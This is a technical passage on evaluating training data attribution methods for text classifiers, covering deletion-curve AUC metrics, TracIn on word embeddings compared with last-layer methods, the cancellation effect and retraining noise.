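Because AUC-DEL+ and AUC-DEL- ignore the gaps between the values of *k*, the same curve can produce different scores. Take an invented proponent curve with a DEL+ of −0.02, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15 at *k* = 10, 20, 50 and 100. The plain average is

(−0.02 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.15) / 4 = −0.080

An area in the usual sense would take the width of each interval into account. Between two neighbouring points, one multiplies the width by the average height, then adds up the results and divides by the total width of 90:

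(10 × −0.035 + 30 × −0.075 + 50 × −0.125) / 90 ≈ −0.098

The plain average is smaller because half of its points lie at *k* = 20 or below, where the curve has barely started to fall. Linear interpolation of the same curve at *k* = 10, 20, 30, …, 100 gives a plain average of −0.097. The choice of formula therefore makes little difference on an evenly spaced grid like the one for toxicity and AG News.

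The weighting of points makes a large difference for textual entailment, where Yeh and colleagues used *k* = 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 200, 400, 600, 800, 1,000 and 5,000. These eleven points have equal weight, so the five at or below 100 make up 45% of the score. An area weighted by interval width would give those five points less than 3% of the weight and would give 80% to the last interval, from 1,000 to 5,000.

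The choice between a plain average and a width-weighted area can even change which method wins. For example, one method might have a DEL+ of −0.10 at all eleven points, while another has no effect up to 1,000 removals and then reaches −0.30 at 5,000. The first method wins on the plain average (−0.10 against −0.03), but the second wins on the width-weighted area (−0.12 against −0.10). The second method's area also depends on a straight line between 1,000 and 5,000 removals, a range in which nothing was tested.

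The plain average is arguably the better choice for this grid. Someone who wants to fix a prediction would rather remove 60 examples than 5,000, and the plain average gives better scores to methods that need fewer removals. But favoring small removals is a judgment about what matters, and here it results from how the grid is spaced.

Tsai and colleagues spaced their removals evenly, at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10% of the training set. The change at 0% is zero apart from noise, so including it makes the average one sixth smaller than it would be over the other five points. Most of their AUC-DEL- values are above 1, and the highest is 4.20. A change in probability can't exceed 1, so they must have measured an unbounded prediction score. Their numbers therefore can't be compared with those of Yeh and colleagues, even though the metric has the same name.

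*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* uses "AUC" differently, to measure how reliably a method's removals can be told apart from random ones, and reports the size of the change separately. A method could score very well on this AUC with a tiny but consistent effect.

One way to avoid these problems is to read the plot horizontally and compare how many removals two methods need for the same change, which doesn't require an AUC. Yeh and colleagues do this once, for textual entailment, where removing 60 examples chosen by one method had more effect than removing 5,000 chosen by another.

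### What the average over test examples hides

An average DEL+ of −0.06 over 40 test comments could mean that every comment lost 0.06, that four comments lost 0.60 and the other 36 didn't move, or that rises for some comments partly cancelled large falls for others. Someone explaining a particular prediction would draw very different conclusions from these cases.

Test examples appear to differ a great deal in how many training images must be removed to change the model's prediction. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues estimated how many of the 50,000 training images one would have to remove before retrained models misclassified the test image on average. Fewer than 40 removals were enough for 20% of the images, and 250 or fewer were enough for about half. The true minimums may be lower, since the search wasn't exhaustive.

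An average curve can look smooth even when no individual curve does. If one image's probability collapses after 30 removals, another's after 120 and a third's after 400, their average falls in three steps. With hundreds of images, the steps merge into a gentle slope, so the slope is not evidence that each removed example contributes a little.

Grouping the test examples by starting probability would help only partly. Yang and colleagues found that confident predictions generally needed more removals to flip, as expected from saturation, but that many flipped after only a few. They used regularised logistic regression, so the pattern may differ in a fully trained network.

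The average also depends on the mix of test examples. The test sets in the 2022 paper were balanced by class, but a deployed filter that sees mostly harmless comments could have a quite different average. Error bars may not include the uncertainty from the choice of test examples. Yeh and colleagues computed their standard deviations by resampling the retraining runs, which shows how much the scores might change with other seeds but not with another 40 comments. The intervals of Tsai and colleagues cover variation in both test examples and networks.

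A plot can show more of the variation by counting examples instead of averaging probabilities. Bae and colleagues plot the share of test examples that the model has misclassified after at most *k* removals, so the line rises when more test examples flip. Because an example stays in the count once it has flipped, the line never falls, and accidental flips accumulate. If noise alone had a 2% chance of flipping an example at each of the six values of *k*, about 11% of the examples would have flipped by the end. Reading the curve therefore requires their random baseline, which removes randomly chosen training examples of the same class as the test example.

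### A checklist for published curves

- Find out what the vertical axis measures (probability, logit, loss, accuracy or a count of flips) and which direction counts as success.
- Look for the mean starting probability. If the paper doesn't give it, use the highest point of DEL- and the lowest point of DEL+ to limit it.
- Check where the baseline comes from and whether the plot includes a point at *k* = 0.
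- Look at both panels. If both lines are on the same side of zero, subtract DEL+ from DEL-.
- Convert *k* into a share of the training set, and check whether the values are evenly spaced before relying on an AUC.
- Compare the number of removals that each method needs for the same change.
- Look for a random-removal line, and find out whether the error bars cover seeds, test examples or both.
- Look for results on individual test examples, or at least for each class.

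## Results on toxicity, news topics and textual entailment

Yeh and colleagues compared TracIn-WE, their word-embedding version of TracIn, with last-layer methods by drawing deletion curves for three text-classification tasks. On every task, removing the examples TracIn-WE ranked highest changed the predictions several times as much as removing those the last-layer methods ranked highest.

### How TracIn works on word embeddings

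A language model first looks up each word in a table that holds a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every entry in its vocabulary. Most entries are whole words, and the rest are fragments that make up rarer words. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other parameters. In BERT-base this table has about 23 million parameters, so storing its full gradient for every training example would take a lot of memory. But a comment with 30 different words uses only 30 rows of the table. The gradient for every other row is zero, because changing those rows would not affect the model's output on that comment.

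When one takes the dot product of two comments' gradients, therefore, only the words that appear in both contribute. The score for a training example *z* and a test example *z′* takes four steps:

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss for the embeddings of the words it contains.
2. Keep the words that appear in both examples.
3. For each shared word, take the dot product of its two gradients.
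4. Add up the results, then do the same at several checkpoints and sum over them, weighted by the learning rate.

Yeh and colleagues used three to five checkpoints from the part of training in which the loss was still falling. For a single checkpoint, and leaving out the learning rate, the score is

T_WE(z, z′) = Σ_w ∇_w L(z) · ∇_w L(z′)

where *w* runs over the shared words and ∇_w is the gradient for the embedding of *w*.

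Because the score is a sum over words, we can see how much each word contributes. For the two comments about laziness, "lazy" contributes −7.6 of the −9.2 total, while "too", "you" and "end" contribute only −0.3 each. Yeh and colleagues scored the same training comment for a second toxic comment, which mentions "the lazy days of summer" and then politely suggests that the reader end their life. Here "lazy" contributes only −0.25 of the −3.45 total, while "end", which the training comment uses in the phrase "end it", contributes −3.12. The training comment is an opponent of both toxic comments, but a different word contributes most to each score.

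The word "lazy" has thirty times as much weight in one comparison as in the other, even though the formula looks like a count of shared words. The weights differ because the gradient for an embedding depends on all the layers above it. A small change to the embedding of "lazy" changes the loss a lot if the word is what makes a comment insulting, but has little effect if it describes a summer.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with four invented sentence pairs that all contain "not". In one pair, the premise is about finding someone annoying and the hypothesis is "I do not like him". In another, the premise is about finding reading boring and the hypothesis is "I do not like to read". Both are entailments, and the dot product for "not" is 0.34. When the second hypothesis becomes "I do not hate burying myself in books", the label changes to contradiction and the dot product falls to −0.12.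 In a pair where "not" is part of "not only", it is −0.05. The gradients for "not" were of similar size in all four pairs, so the dot products differ mostly because the gradients point in different directions. Four pairs are too few to show how often this happens in real data, but they show that the score can separate different uses of a word.

BERT also adds the same two markers to the start and end of every input, so even two texts with no words in common share these entries. The markers' gradients depend on the whole text, so TracIn-WE can give such pairs a score. In the no-overlap test on toxic comments, however, removing them had little or no effect unless the embeddings stayed fixed during training.

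For long texts, Yeh and colleagues also tried a version that stores only the ten largest word gradients of each example. This version needs less memory and keeps repeated, unimportant words from adding up to a large score. They used ten in every experiment and did not tune the number.

### A control for word overlap

If TracIn-WE beats last-layer methods, the explanation could simply be that it looks at words, and that examples with the same words tend to influence each other. Yeh and colleagues built a control to test this. It starts from the formula for last-layer TracIn, which splits into two factors:

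T_last(z, z′) = [f(z) · f(z′)] × [e(z) · e(z′)]

Here *f* is the vector of features that enters the last layer, and *e* is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the class scores. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the second factor is 2(1 − p)(1 − p′) when the labels match and −2(1 − p)(1 − p′) when they differ, where *p* and *p′* are the probabilities of the correct classes. Its magnitude is large for training examples that the model gets badly wrong.

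The control keeps the second factor and replaces the first with TF-IDF similarity, a measure from text search that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. TF-IDF uses no information about how the model processes a word in context. If word overlap fully explained TracIn-WE's performance, the control should do about as well.

### Toxicity and news topics

The toxicity classifier reached 96% accuracy and the AG News classifier 90%. For AG News, Yeh and colleagues again used 50,000 training items and removed between 10 and 100 of them. The four AG News topics are world news, sports, business, and science and technology.

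The table gives the AUC-DEL values for toxicity, news topics and textual entailment. A good method has a large negative AUC-DEL+ and a large positive AUC-DEL-.

| Method | Toxicity, DEL+ | Toxicity, DEL- | AG News, DEL+ | AG News, DEL- | MNLI, DEL+ | MNLI, DEL- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, last layer | −0.008 | 0.014 | −0.018 | 0.033 | not tested | not tested |
| Representer points | −0.008 | 0.021 | −0.016 | 0.028 | not tested | not tested |
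| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | 0.023 | −0.021 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| TF-IDF control | −0.067 | 0.063 | −0.090 | 0.072 | −0.004 | 0.005 |
| TracIn-WE | −0.100 | 0.149 | −0.166 | 0.130 | not tested | not tested |
| TracIn-WE, ten words | −0.099 | 0.151 | −0.174 | 0.131 | −0.198 | 0.169 |

On toxicity, removing TracIn-WE's top proponents lowered the probability of the correct class by an average of 10 percentage points over the ten values of *k*, compared with 1.3 points for last-layer TracIn. On both tasks, removing the 10 examples at either end of TracIn-WE's ranking had more effect than removing the 100 at the same end of last-layer TracIn's.

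The three last-layer methods use quite different formulas but give almost the same results. This suggests that their common problem comes from the layer, or something associated with it, rather than from how each method combines gradients.

The TF-IDF control did much better than the last-layer methods. On toxicity, it had about two thirds of TracIn-WE's effect for proponents and two fifths for opponents. On AG News, it had a little over half for both. Shared words, labels and training errors are enough to find many influential examples in these datasets. TracIn-WE's remaining advantage over the control is the evidence that context matters.

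Yeh and colleagues describe TracIn-WE's advantage over last-layer methods as four- to tenfold. This ratio is sensitive to small changes because it divides by numbers close to zero. Their preprint contains a second set of results for the same two tasks. On toxicity, it gives TracIn-WE an AUC-DEL+ of −0.105 and last-layer TracIn one of −0.025, a ratio of about 4, whereas the table's figures give nearly 8. The difference between the two methods is similar, at 0.080 in the second set and 0.087 in the table. For opponents, the ratio is about 17 in one set and 6 in the other. The exact ratio depends on which set one uses, but TracIn-WE does far better than the last-layer methods in both.

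### Other models

The toxicity model has only two layers and represents each word by 128 numbers, so nearly all of its parameters are in the embedding table. Its last layer uses only 256 weights to turn 128 features into two class scores. Comparing the first and last layers therefore also means comparing millions of parameters with a few hundred.

Yeh and colleagues report that the advantage of word embeddings held for different models. For example, they repeated the toxicity test on RoBERTa-Base, a relative of BERT-base that was pretrained longer and on more text. RoBERTa-Base is far larger than the original toxicity model, so the result does not seem to depend on the network being small.

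The small convolutional network trained from scratch on AG News reached 87% accuracy. TracIn-WE again did best overall, with an AUC-DEL+ of −0.077 and an AUC-DEL- of 0.045, while the last-layer methods' scores stayed near zero or had the wrong sign. But the TF-IDF control came close to TracIn-WE, at −0.072 and 0.038. A network trained from scratch on news items learns its vocabulary only from those items, so shared words may account for more of the influence than they do in a pretrained model. For this network, the experiment gives little evidence that the context in TracIn-WE's gradients adds much.

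On the convolutional network, the ten-word version was better than full TracIn-WE at finding proponents (−0.094) but worse at finding opponents (0.016). The two versions had nearly identical results on the two BERT tasks.

Yeh and colleagues also tested a version that matches synonyms, not only identical words. They report that it did about as well as TracIn-WE, but its column in the results table appears to contain a copying error, so the claim can't be checked against the table.

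### Textual entailment

Each MNLI pair is a premise sentence followed by a hypothesis sentence, labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to 84% accuracy and chose ten test pairs with each label.

The ten-word version of TracIn-WE had a larger effect here than on the toxicity task, with an AUC-DEL+ of −0.198. The largest removal, of 5,000 pairs, can't account for all of this. Even if it had lowered every probability from 1 to 0, the average change in probability across the other ten values of *k* would still have been about −0.12. Each of those ten removals involved at most 1,000 pairs, or 0.23% of the data.

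Both other methods had effects close to zero. Last-layer TracIn had the wrong sign for proponents (0.006) and a small effect for opponents (0.026). Removing 5,000 examples chosen by last-layer TracIn also had less effect than removing 60 chosen by another method. The appendix names the synonym version as the other method, but that version was not among the three in the MNLI experiment, so it was probably the ten-word version.

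The TF-IDF control did well on toxicity and topics but had almost no effect on MNLI. Yeh and colleagues suggest that word overlap is a poor measure of similarity for this task because one negation can reverse the label. For example, "I think reading is very boring" entails "I do not like to read" but contradicts "I do like to read", although the two hypotheses differ by only one word. TF-IDF makes this worse by giving little weight to very common words such as "not".

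In a toxic comment, by contrast, a single insult often determines the label, and the name of a football club is usually enough to identify a sports story. The model probably learned what such a word implies from training examples that contain it, and a search for rare shared words will find many of these examples.

Shared words still matter for entailment. TracIn-WE can only compare entries that two texts have in common, including the start and end markers, and it had its largest effect on MNLI. The TF-IDF control does not measure whether "not" plays the same role in both pairs. The four invented pairs suggest that the word gradients may capture this. The MNLI result fits this explanation but does not confirm it, since TracIn-WE and the control also differ in other ways. There were also only 30 test pairs, so a few of them could have had a large effect on the average.

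### The same proponents for every comment

A more basic fault of the last-layer rankings is that they hardly depend on the test comment. Yeh and colleagues took a training comment that last-layer TracIn ranked as the top proponent of one test comment and checked its rank for 40 randomly chosen test comments. It was among the top 20 proponents or the top 20 opponents for 39 of them.

They traced this to the factor for training error. On average, 49 of the top 100 examples under last-layer TracIn were also in the top 100 by training error alone, while only 22 were in the top 100 by feature similarity. The method therefore picked out training comments that the model had got badly wrong more than comments related to the test comment.

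For example, a long test comment about an editing dispute and an abusive test message to a Wikipedia editor have the same two top proponents, in opposite order. Both proponents are training comments that insult somebody but are labeled "non-toxic". They may well have confused the model in general, but there is no obvious reason they should be the most important examples for either prediction.

TracIn-WE's rankings for the same comment about the editing dispute are more specific but seem stranger at first. Its top proponent is a polite message about the sources for an article on François Asselineau, a French politician. The two texts share the token "ass", which BERT's tokenizer splits off from "Asselineau" and presumably also from "assimilating" in the test comment. The top two opponents use "ass" as a word and are labeled "toxic". A model trained on harmless text containing this token may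 be less likely to treat it as an insult, so the message about Asselineau could have influenced the prediction even though no human reader would judge it similar or relevant to the test comment.

### The cancellation effect

Yeh and colleagues explain the last layer's weakness by what they call the cancellation effect. Almost every training example uses the parameters near the output, so almost every example gets a sizeable score through them. Some examples push a parameter up and others push it down, and most of these changes cancel out during training. The scores include all the changes, even though the parameter may hardly have moved.

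Their argument starts with the bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Suppose a model predicts a number for each of many cities, using a separate weight for each city and one bias for all of them. One perfect solution sets every city's weight to the right answer and leaves the bias at zero. Only the training example for Paris affects the Paris weight, but the examples for all the other cities also move the bias, and so get scores for Paris. These scores add nothing useful to the ranking, because the model doesn't need the bias.

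To measure the effect, Yeh and colleagues define a cancellation ratio for a set of attribution scores *I*:

C(I) = Σ |I(z, z′)| / |Σ I(z, z′)|

Both sums run over all pairs of training and test examples. The ratio is 1 if every score has the same sign, and very large if positive and negative scores nearly balance.

In the convolutional network for AG News, the ratio was 289.2 for scores from the biases and 31.6 for scores from the other weights. Although the biases make up only 102 of the network's roughly 21,000 parameters outside the embeddings, leaving them out of the TracIn score improved AUC-DEL+ from −0.036 to −0.065 and AUC-DEL- from 0.011 to 0.046. The later experiments also left out the biases.

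The ratio also rises from the first layer of this network to the last. The table includes the gap between the two AUC values.

| Layers used for TracIn | Cancellation ratio | AUC-DEL+ | AUC-DEL- | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 14.6 | −0.077 | 0.045 | 0.122 |
| Second | 31.5 | −0.075 | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| Third | 80.0 | 0.012 | 0.006 | −0.006 |
| Last | 156.9 | −0.016 | −0.032 | −0.016 |
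| All | 31.6 | −0.065 | 0.046 | 0.111 |

The less cancellation a layer had, the better it did in the deletion test, and the large drop comes between the second and third layers. Yeh and colleagues also point out that the first layer alone outperformed all the layers together, which they take as a sign that including the later layers does harm. However, the advantage is small and appears only in AUC-DEL+. On AUC-DEL-, the first layer and the full set are practically tied.

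The bias experiment is better evidence for the cancellation effect because it changes only which parameters enter the score. The comparison of layers is harder to interpret because layers differ in more than their cancellation ratios. For example, later layers keep less information about individual words. In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues suggest that this contributes to the poor results because the features entering the last layer are too condensed to measure whether two sentences are similar. The TF-IDF control improved the ranking by replacing only the similarity of features, which fits their explanation. The improvement also fits the cancellation effect, since two short comments often have no informative words in common, so TF-IDF gives many pairs a score near zero and leaves less to cancel.

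The ratio is a limited measure of quality. Some cancellation is genuine, because a training set contains both proponents and opponents of most predictions. The ratio can also mislead because a small shift in the balance of positive and negative scores changes it greatly. At a ratio of 14.6, scores of one sign make up about 53% of the total magnitude, and at 156.9 they make up about 50.3%, so even the word embeddings show almost complete cancellation. In later experiments on larger models, *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found the ratio unreliable and middle layers more useful than the first.

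### Opponents on smaller versions of the same datasets

Tsai and colleagues returned to the toxicity and AG News data in 2023, with smaller tasks and many more retrained networks. They kept about 6,000 training examples for each of two classes, which were toxic and non-toxic comments in one dataset and world news and sports in the other. They trained a three-layer convolutional network from scratch as the classifier, and it reached 80% accuracy on toxicity and 93% on news. For each dataset they trained 200 networks with different starting weights and tested ten examples on each, removing up to 10% of the training data.

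Their scores are importance times similarity, so they could vary the two parts separately. The importance is a derivative of the loss on the training example. One can compute it from the finished model or sum its values over the training steps that used the example. Summing avoids a problem with the finished model, which fits most examples well and so gives a derivative close to zero, even for examples from which it learned a great deal.

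The table shows AUC-DEL- for the main combinations. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in each direction.

| Similarity | Importance | Toxicity | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer features | Refitted last layer (representer points) | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer features | Tracked | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Last-layer features with inverse Hessian | Finished model (influence functions) | 0.26 | 0.75 |
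| Last-layer features with inverse Hessian | Tracked | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Gradients of all layers | Summed over checkpoints (TracIn) | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Gradients of all layers, finished model | Tracked | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Random removal | None | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Only the rankings of the methods, not the sizes of these values, can be compared with those of Yeh and colleagues. TracIn on all layers did far better than influence functions or representer points on the last layer, in line with the 2022 results. On toxicity, last-layer influence functions were not clearly better than random removal. Tsai and colleagues did not test word embeddings alone, though more than 90% of their network's parameters are embeddings.

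Tsai and colleagues read the contrast as support for the view that the last layer is less informative about text classifiers. Their table suggests that the choice of layer is only part of the explanation. On toxicity, the similarity of last-layer features with tracked importance scored 1.34, while representer points, which use the same features, scored 0.37. Switching to the gradients of all layers raised the score further, to 2.08. The better measure of importance therefore made a larger difference than the additional layers on toxicity, as it did on AG News.

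The inverse Hessian also seems to have hurt performance. Adding it to the method that used tracked importance and the last layer lowered the score from 1.34 to 0.42 on toxicity and from 2.14 to 0.92 on AG News. Tsai and colleagues used a random approximation of the inverse Hessian, so the problem may be the approximation rather than the idea behind influence functions. On two image datasets, where they could apply influence functions to the whole network, the version with tracked importance was among the best methods.

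These results don't explain why last-layer TracIn, which also collects its information during training, had hardly any effect in the 2022 experiments. The size of the removals may be one reason. Tsai and colleagues deleted up to about 1,200 of 12,000 examples, compared with at most 100 of 50,000 in the original toxicity test. A ranking that puts the most influential examples somewhere in its top tenth can do well on the larger removals and still fail when only its top 100 are removed.

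## Retraining noise and the missing baselines

Fine-tuning the same toxicity model twice on the same 50,000 comments produces somewhat different probabilities. A change in these probabilities after a deletion may therefore have nothing to do with the deleted comments. How far one can trust a deletion curve depends on how large this retraining noise is compared with the effect of the deletion.

### Why the same data give different models

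Training uses random numbers in several places. BERT comes with pretrained weights, but the new layer that turns its features into class scores starts from random ones. The program shuffles the examples before each pass, which changes the batches, the small groups of examples used for each training step. Many recipes also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, and image classifiers often train on randomly flipped or shifted copies of each picture. Even with every seed fixed, some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding.

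Retraining noise would not matter if the loss had a single minimum and training reached it. But a deep network's loss has many minima, and small differences early in training can lead to different ones. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats training as sampling: the training set determines a distribution of possible models, and each run draws one of them. In these terms, a deletion changes the distribution, and DEL+ and DEL- estimate how far the mean of one output moves.

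Removing an example can also change the spread of the output. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with each other. They found handwritten digits with a similar effect. A deletion curve would show little for such examples because it plots only the mean, but the maintainers of a comment filter might well want to know which comments keep its behavior stable across retrainings. *f-INE* (2025) also compares whole distributions, and defines influence through a statistical test of whether the results with and without an example can be told apart.

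### What averaging does to the noise

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* splits the output of a retrained model into two parts:

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

Here *S* is the training set that remains after deletion and *ξ* stands for all the random choices in the run. *F*(*S*) is the expected output, which one would get by averaging over endless runs on *S*, and *ε* is the noise, which averages to zero. If the noise has variance σ², the mean of *R* independent runs has the same expected value and a noise variance of

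σ² / R

The typical error shrinks with the square root of *R*, so halving it takes four times as many runs. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* gives the same rule for the leave-one-out effect, where estimating one effect to within a standard deviation of *s* requires training on the order of 1/*s*² models.

A point on a deletion curve is a difference between two outputs, and both are noisy. With *R* runs after the deletion and *R*₀ runs on the full data, all independent and equally noisy, the variance of the difference is

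σ²/R + σ²/R₀

Averaging ten runs on each side gives a variance of 0.2σ². Comparing the average of ten retrained models with a single original model gives 1.1σ², and even a thousand retrained models would leave the variance above σ². Averaging the retrained models therefore helps little unless one also averages the baseline.

Averaging doesn't help predict a single future run. *MAGIC* calls the remaining error irreducible because it comes from the randomness of training, which no attribution to data can account for.

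### How large the noise is

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* compared noise with signal using models trained on hundreds of random subsets, each half the size of the training data, with 20 or 40 seeds per subset. The signal is the variance of the expected output across subsets, and the noise is the variance across seeds on the same subset. The table gives the median ratio of the two variances over the test examples. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

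| Data and model | Training | Subsets × seeds | Noise-to-signal ratio, one run | Same ratio, mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | From scratch | 300 × 40 | 3.43 | 0.34 |
| QNLI, BERT-base | Fine-tuning | 400 × 20 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | Fine-tuning | 400 × 20 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

For the typical CIFAR-10 image, a single network's output depends more on its seed than on which half of the training set it was trained on. The two language models are much less noisy, probably in part because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. The GPT-2 figure also excludes any shift that a seed causes in all subsets alike, because the paper subtracts this noise first.

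These ratios describe large random subsets, while the toxicity test removed at most 100 comments. A rough calculation shows how much this difference in size could matter. Suppose each of 50,000 training examples raises or lowers an output by the same small amount *a*, half of them in each direction, and that the effects add up. The expected output then varies between random halves of the data with a standard deviation of about 112*a*. Removing 100 true proponents lowers it by 100*a*, while removing 100 random examples typically moves it up or down by about 10*a*.

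With BERT's ratio of 0.19, the noise left after ten runs has a standard deviation of about 15*a*. A perfect ranking would be easy to detect, but one with a quarter of its effect would be hard to detect on a single test example. With the ratio from CIFAR-10, the remaining noise is about 65*a*, so even a perfect ranking might not be detectable without averaging over many test examples. In practice, some examples matter far more than others, which makes a good ranking easier to detect than this calculation suggests, but the noise is still most likely to hide methods that work only slightly.

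### Removing one example at a time

The signal is weakest when only one example is removed. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how weak the signal is on two easy image tasks, telling handwritten zeros from ones (MNIST) and the letter A from B (CoMNIST). They trained small convolutional networks on about 1,000 and 800 images, respectively. For each of 200 test images, they measured the leave-one-out effect of every training image, using the same initial weights with and without that image. They then repeated this from different initial weights and compared the two sets of effects.

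An image's measured effect on one network barely predicted its effect on the next. The correlation was 0.043 for the digits and 0.008 for the letters. Of the tenth of training images with the highest effects in one set, only 19% and 12%, respectively, were also in the top tenth of the other, compared with 10% by chance. Changing only the order of the data gave correlations of 0.112 and 0.004.

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard averaged the effects over two separate groups of 20 models. For the digits, the correlation between the groups was 0.595, up from 0.238 between single models. For the letters, it stayed at 0.007, perhaps because the networks classified nearly all the test images correctly and removing one letter in 800 had too small an effect to detect. The 0.238 is puzzling because these models differed in both initial weights and data order, yet agreed better than models that differed in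 only one. The earlier figures came from only six pairs of runs, which may be too few for a reliable estimate.

Influence functions were just as unstable, with correlations of 0.023 and 0.000 across initial weights. The other attribution methods gave scores far more stable than the effects they are supposed to predict. For example, TracIn scores computed from checkpoints had correlations of 0.78 for the digits and 0.79 for the letters. A method can rank examples similarly for every seed even when the actual effect of removing each one changes, so stable scores are not evidence of accuracy. Yeh and colleagues cite this instability as a reason to average over retrained models in their deletion curves.

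Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested which effects could be distinguished from noise. They used 150 training images of three digits and 500 from CIFAR-10, few enough to test every pair of a training and a test image. For each pair, they collected 50 models trained with the training image and 50 trained without it. Each set consisted of the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs. They then used a t-test to calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no effect.

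| What varied between runs | Mean p-value, digits | Mean p-value, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batches only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Only one of the four average p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values averaging 0.5, so a mean of 0.692 suggests that the test is miscalibrated. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent. The comparison between rows is more informative than the values themselves, and it suggests that the initial weights are the larger source of noise. Fine-tuning avoids most of this noise because only the new last layer starts from random values.

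The results also depend on the model. With only the batches varying, the mean p-value for the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer, although the last two had about the same number of trainable parameters. Most of the experiments contained some pairs with a consistent effect. Such pairs were usually rare, but they made up nearly all the pairs for the two-layer network on digits when only the batches varied. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods on the pairs with a consistent effect. This would make the evaluation more reliable, but it would test the methods only on unusually clear cases.

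### The 2022 results with their standard deviations

Deletion curves have an advantage over these tests because they remove at least ten examples and average over many test examples. Yeh and colleagues estimated the remaining noise by bootstrapping (resampling) the ten retraining runs. The table gives TracIn-WE's lead over other methods and, in brackets, the lead divided by the standard deviation of the difference. That standard deviation is calculated from Yeh and colleagues' figures, assuming that the two methods' errors are independent.

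| Task and model | Compared with | Lead on AUC-DEL+ | Lead on AUC-DEL- |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BERT-small | TracIn, last layer | 0.087 (17) | 0.126 (25) |
| Toxicity, BERT-small | TF-IDF control | 0.033 (8) | 0.086 (13) |
| AG News, BERT-small | TracIn, last layer | 0.145 (16) | 0.102 (13) |
| AG News, BERT-small | TF-IDF control | 0.076 (9) | 0.058 (7) |
| MNLI, BERT-base (ten-word version) | TracIn, last layer | 0.204 (9) | 0.143 (5) |
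| Toxicity, RoBERTa-Base | TracIn, last layer | 0.031 (1.5) | 0.030 (1.0) |
| Toxicity, RoBERTa-Base | Influence functions, last layer | 0.019 (0.7) | 0.010 (0.4) |

Retraining noise cannot explain TracIn-WE's leads on the three BERT tasks. Even its smaller lead over the TF-IDF control, which is the evidence that context matters, is many standard deviations.

On RoBERTa, however, TracIn-WE has an AUC-DEL+ of −0.030 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and last-layer influence functions have −0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Yeh and colleagues call TracIn-WE's advantage significant, but the difference is less than the two methods' combined standard deviation. If the true lead is 0.019, they would have needed about 74 retraining runs per point instead of ten for that lead to reach two standard deviations. The MNLI experiment is better evidence that the advantage extends beyond very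 small models.

The RoBERTa standard deviations are also too large for independent errors. Forty comments, ten values of *k* and ten runs make 4,000 retrained models for each score. A probability can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the average of 4,000 independent ones can't have one above 0.008. The reported values range from 0.013 to 0.027. Either there were fewer models than in the BERT experiment or the models shared some of their error, perhaps because the same ten seeds were used for every comment. If the attribution methods also shared seeds, part of the error would cancel in comparisons between them, and the lead could be more reliable than it looks from the table. Standard deviations of the differences would show whether it is, but the paper reports standard deviations only for the separate scores.

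The bootstrap leaves out the choice of test comments, which could easily add more uncertainty than the retraining runs. If the change in probability had a standard deviation of 0.2 across comments, the mean over 40 comments would have a standard error of 0.03, ten times the 0.003 reported for TracIn-WE on toxicity.

The toxicity result would probably survive this. In an extreme case, the whole lead of 0.087 over last-layer TracIn would come from four of the 40 comments, each falling by 0.87 more under TracIn-WE, with no difference for the other 36. The standard error of the lead would then be about 0.04, so the lead would still be about two standard errors above zero. The lead is safer if it is spread over more comments, as seems likely. The lead over the TF-IDF control on proponents is less than half as large, and judging how safe it is would require the results for individual comments.

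### Fixing mistakes, and fixing nothing

The 2022 experiment on 40 misclassified comments shows how much a baseline can change how a result is interpreted. For each comment, Yeh and colleagues removed the top opponents, retrained ten times and counted how often the new models classified the comment correctly. Removing 50 opponents chosen by the ten-word version of TracIn-WE fixed the mistake 73% of the time, compared with 33% for 50 chosen by last-layer influence functions. Overall accuracy fell by 0.01% with either method.

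Retraining with nothing removed fixed 30% of the errors. The deletions chosen by influence functions raised this to 33%, and those chosen by TracIn-WE raised it to 73%. Each percentage is based on 400 retraining outcomes. If those outcomes are independent, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points, so the 3-point gain from influence functions may be noise. Blanking out one word in each of 200 opponents chosen by influence functions also fixed 30%, the same as retraining with nothing removed.

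The baseline is so high partly because these comments were borderline. The experimenters chose misclassified comments with a predicted probability between 0.3 and 0.7. With two classes, the correct class of a misclassified comment has a probability below 0.5, so here it was between 0.3 and 0.5, or a logit between −0.85 and 0. If retraining moved the logit randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, between 20% and 50% of these comments would become correctly classified. A comment whose correct class had a probability of 0.02 would almost never do so.

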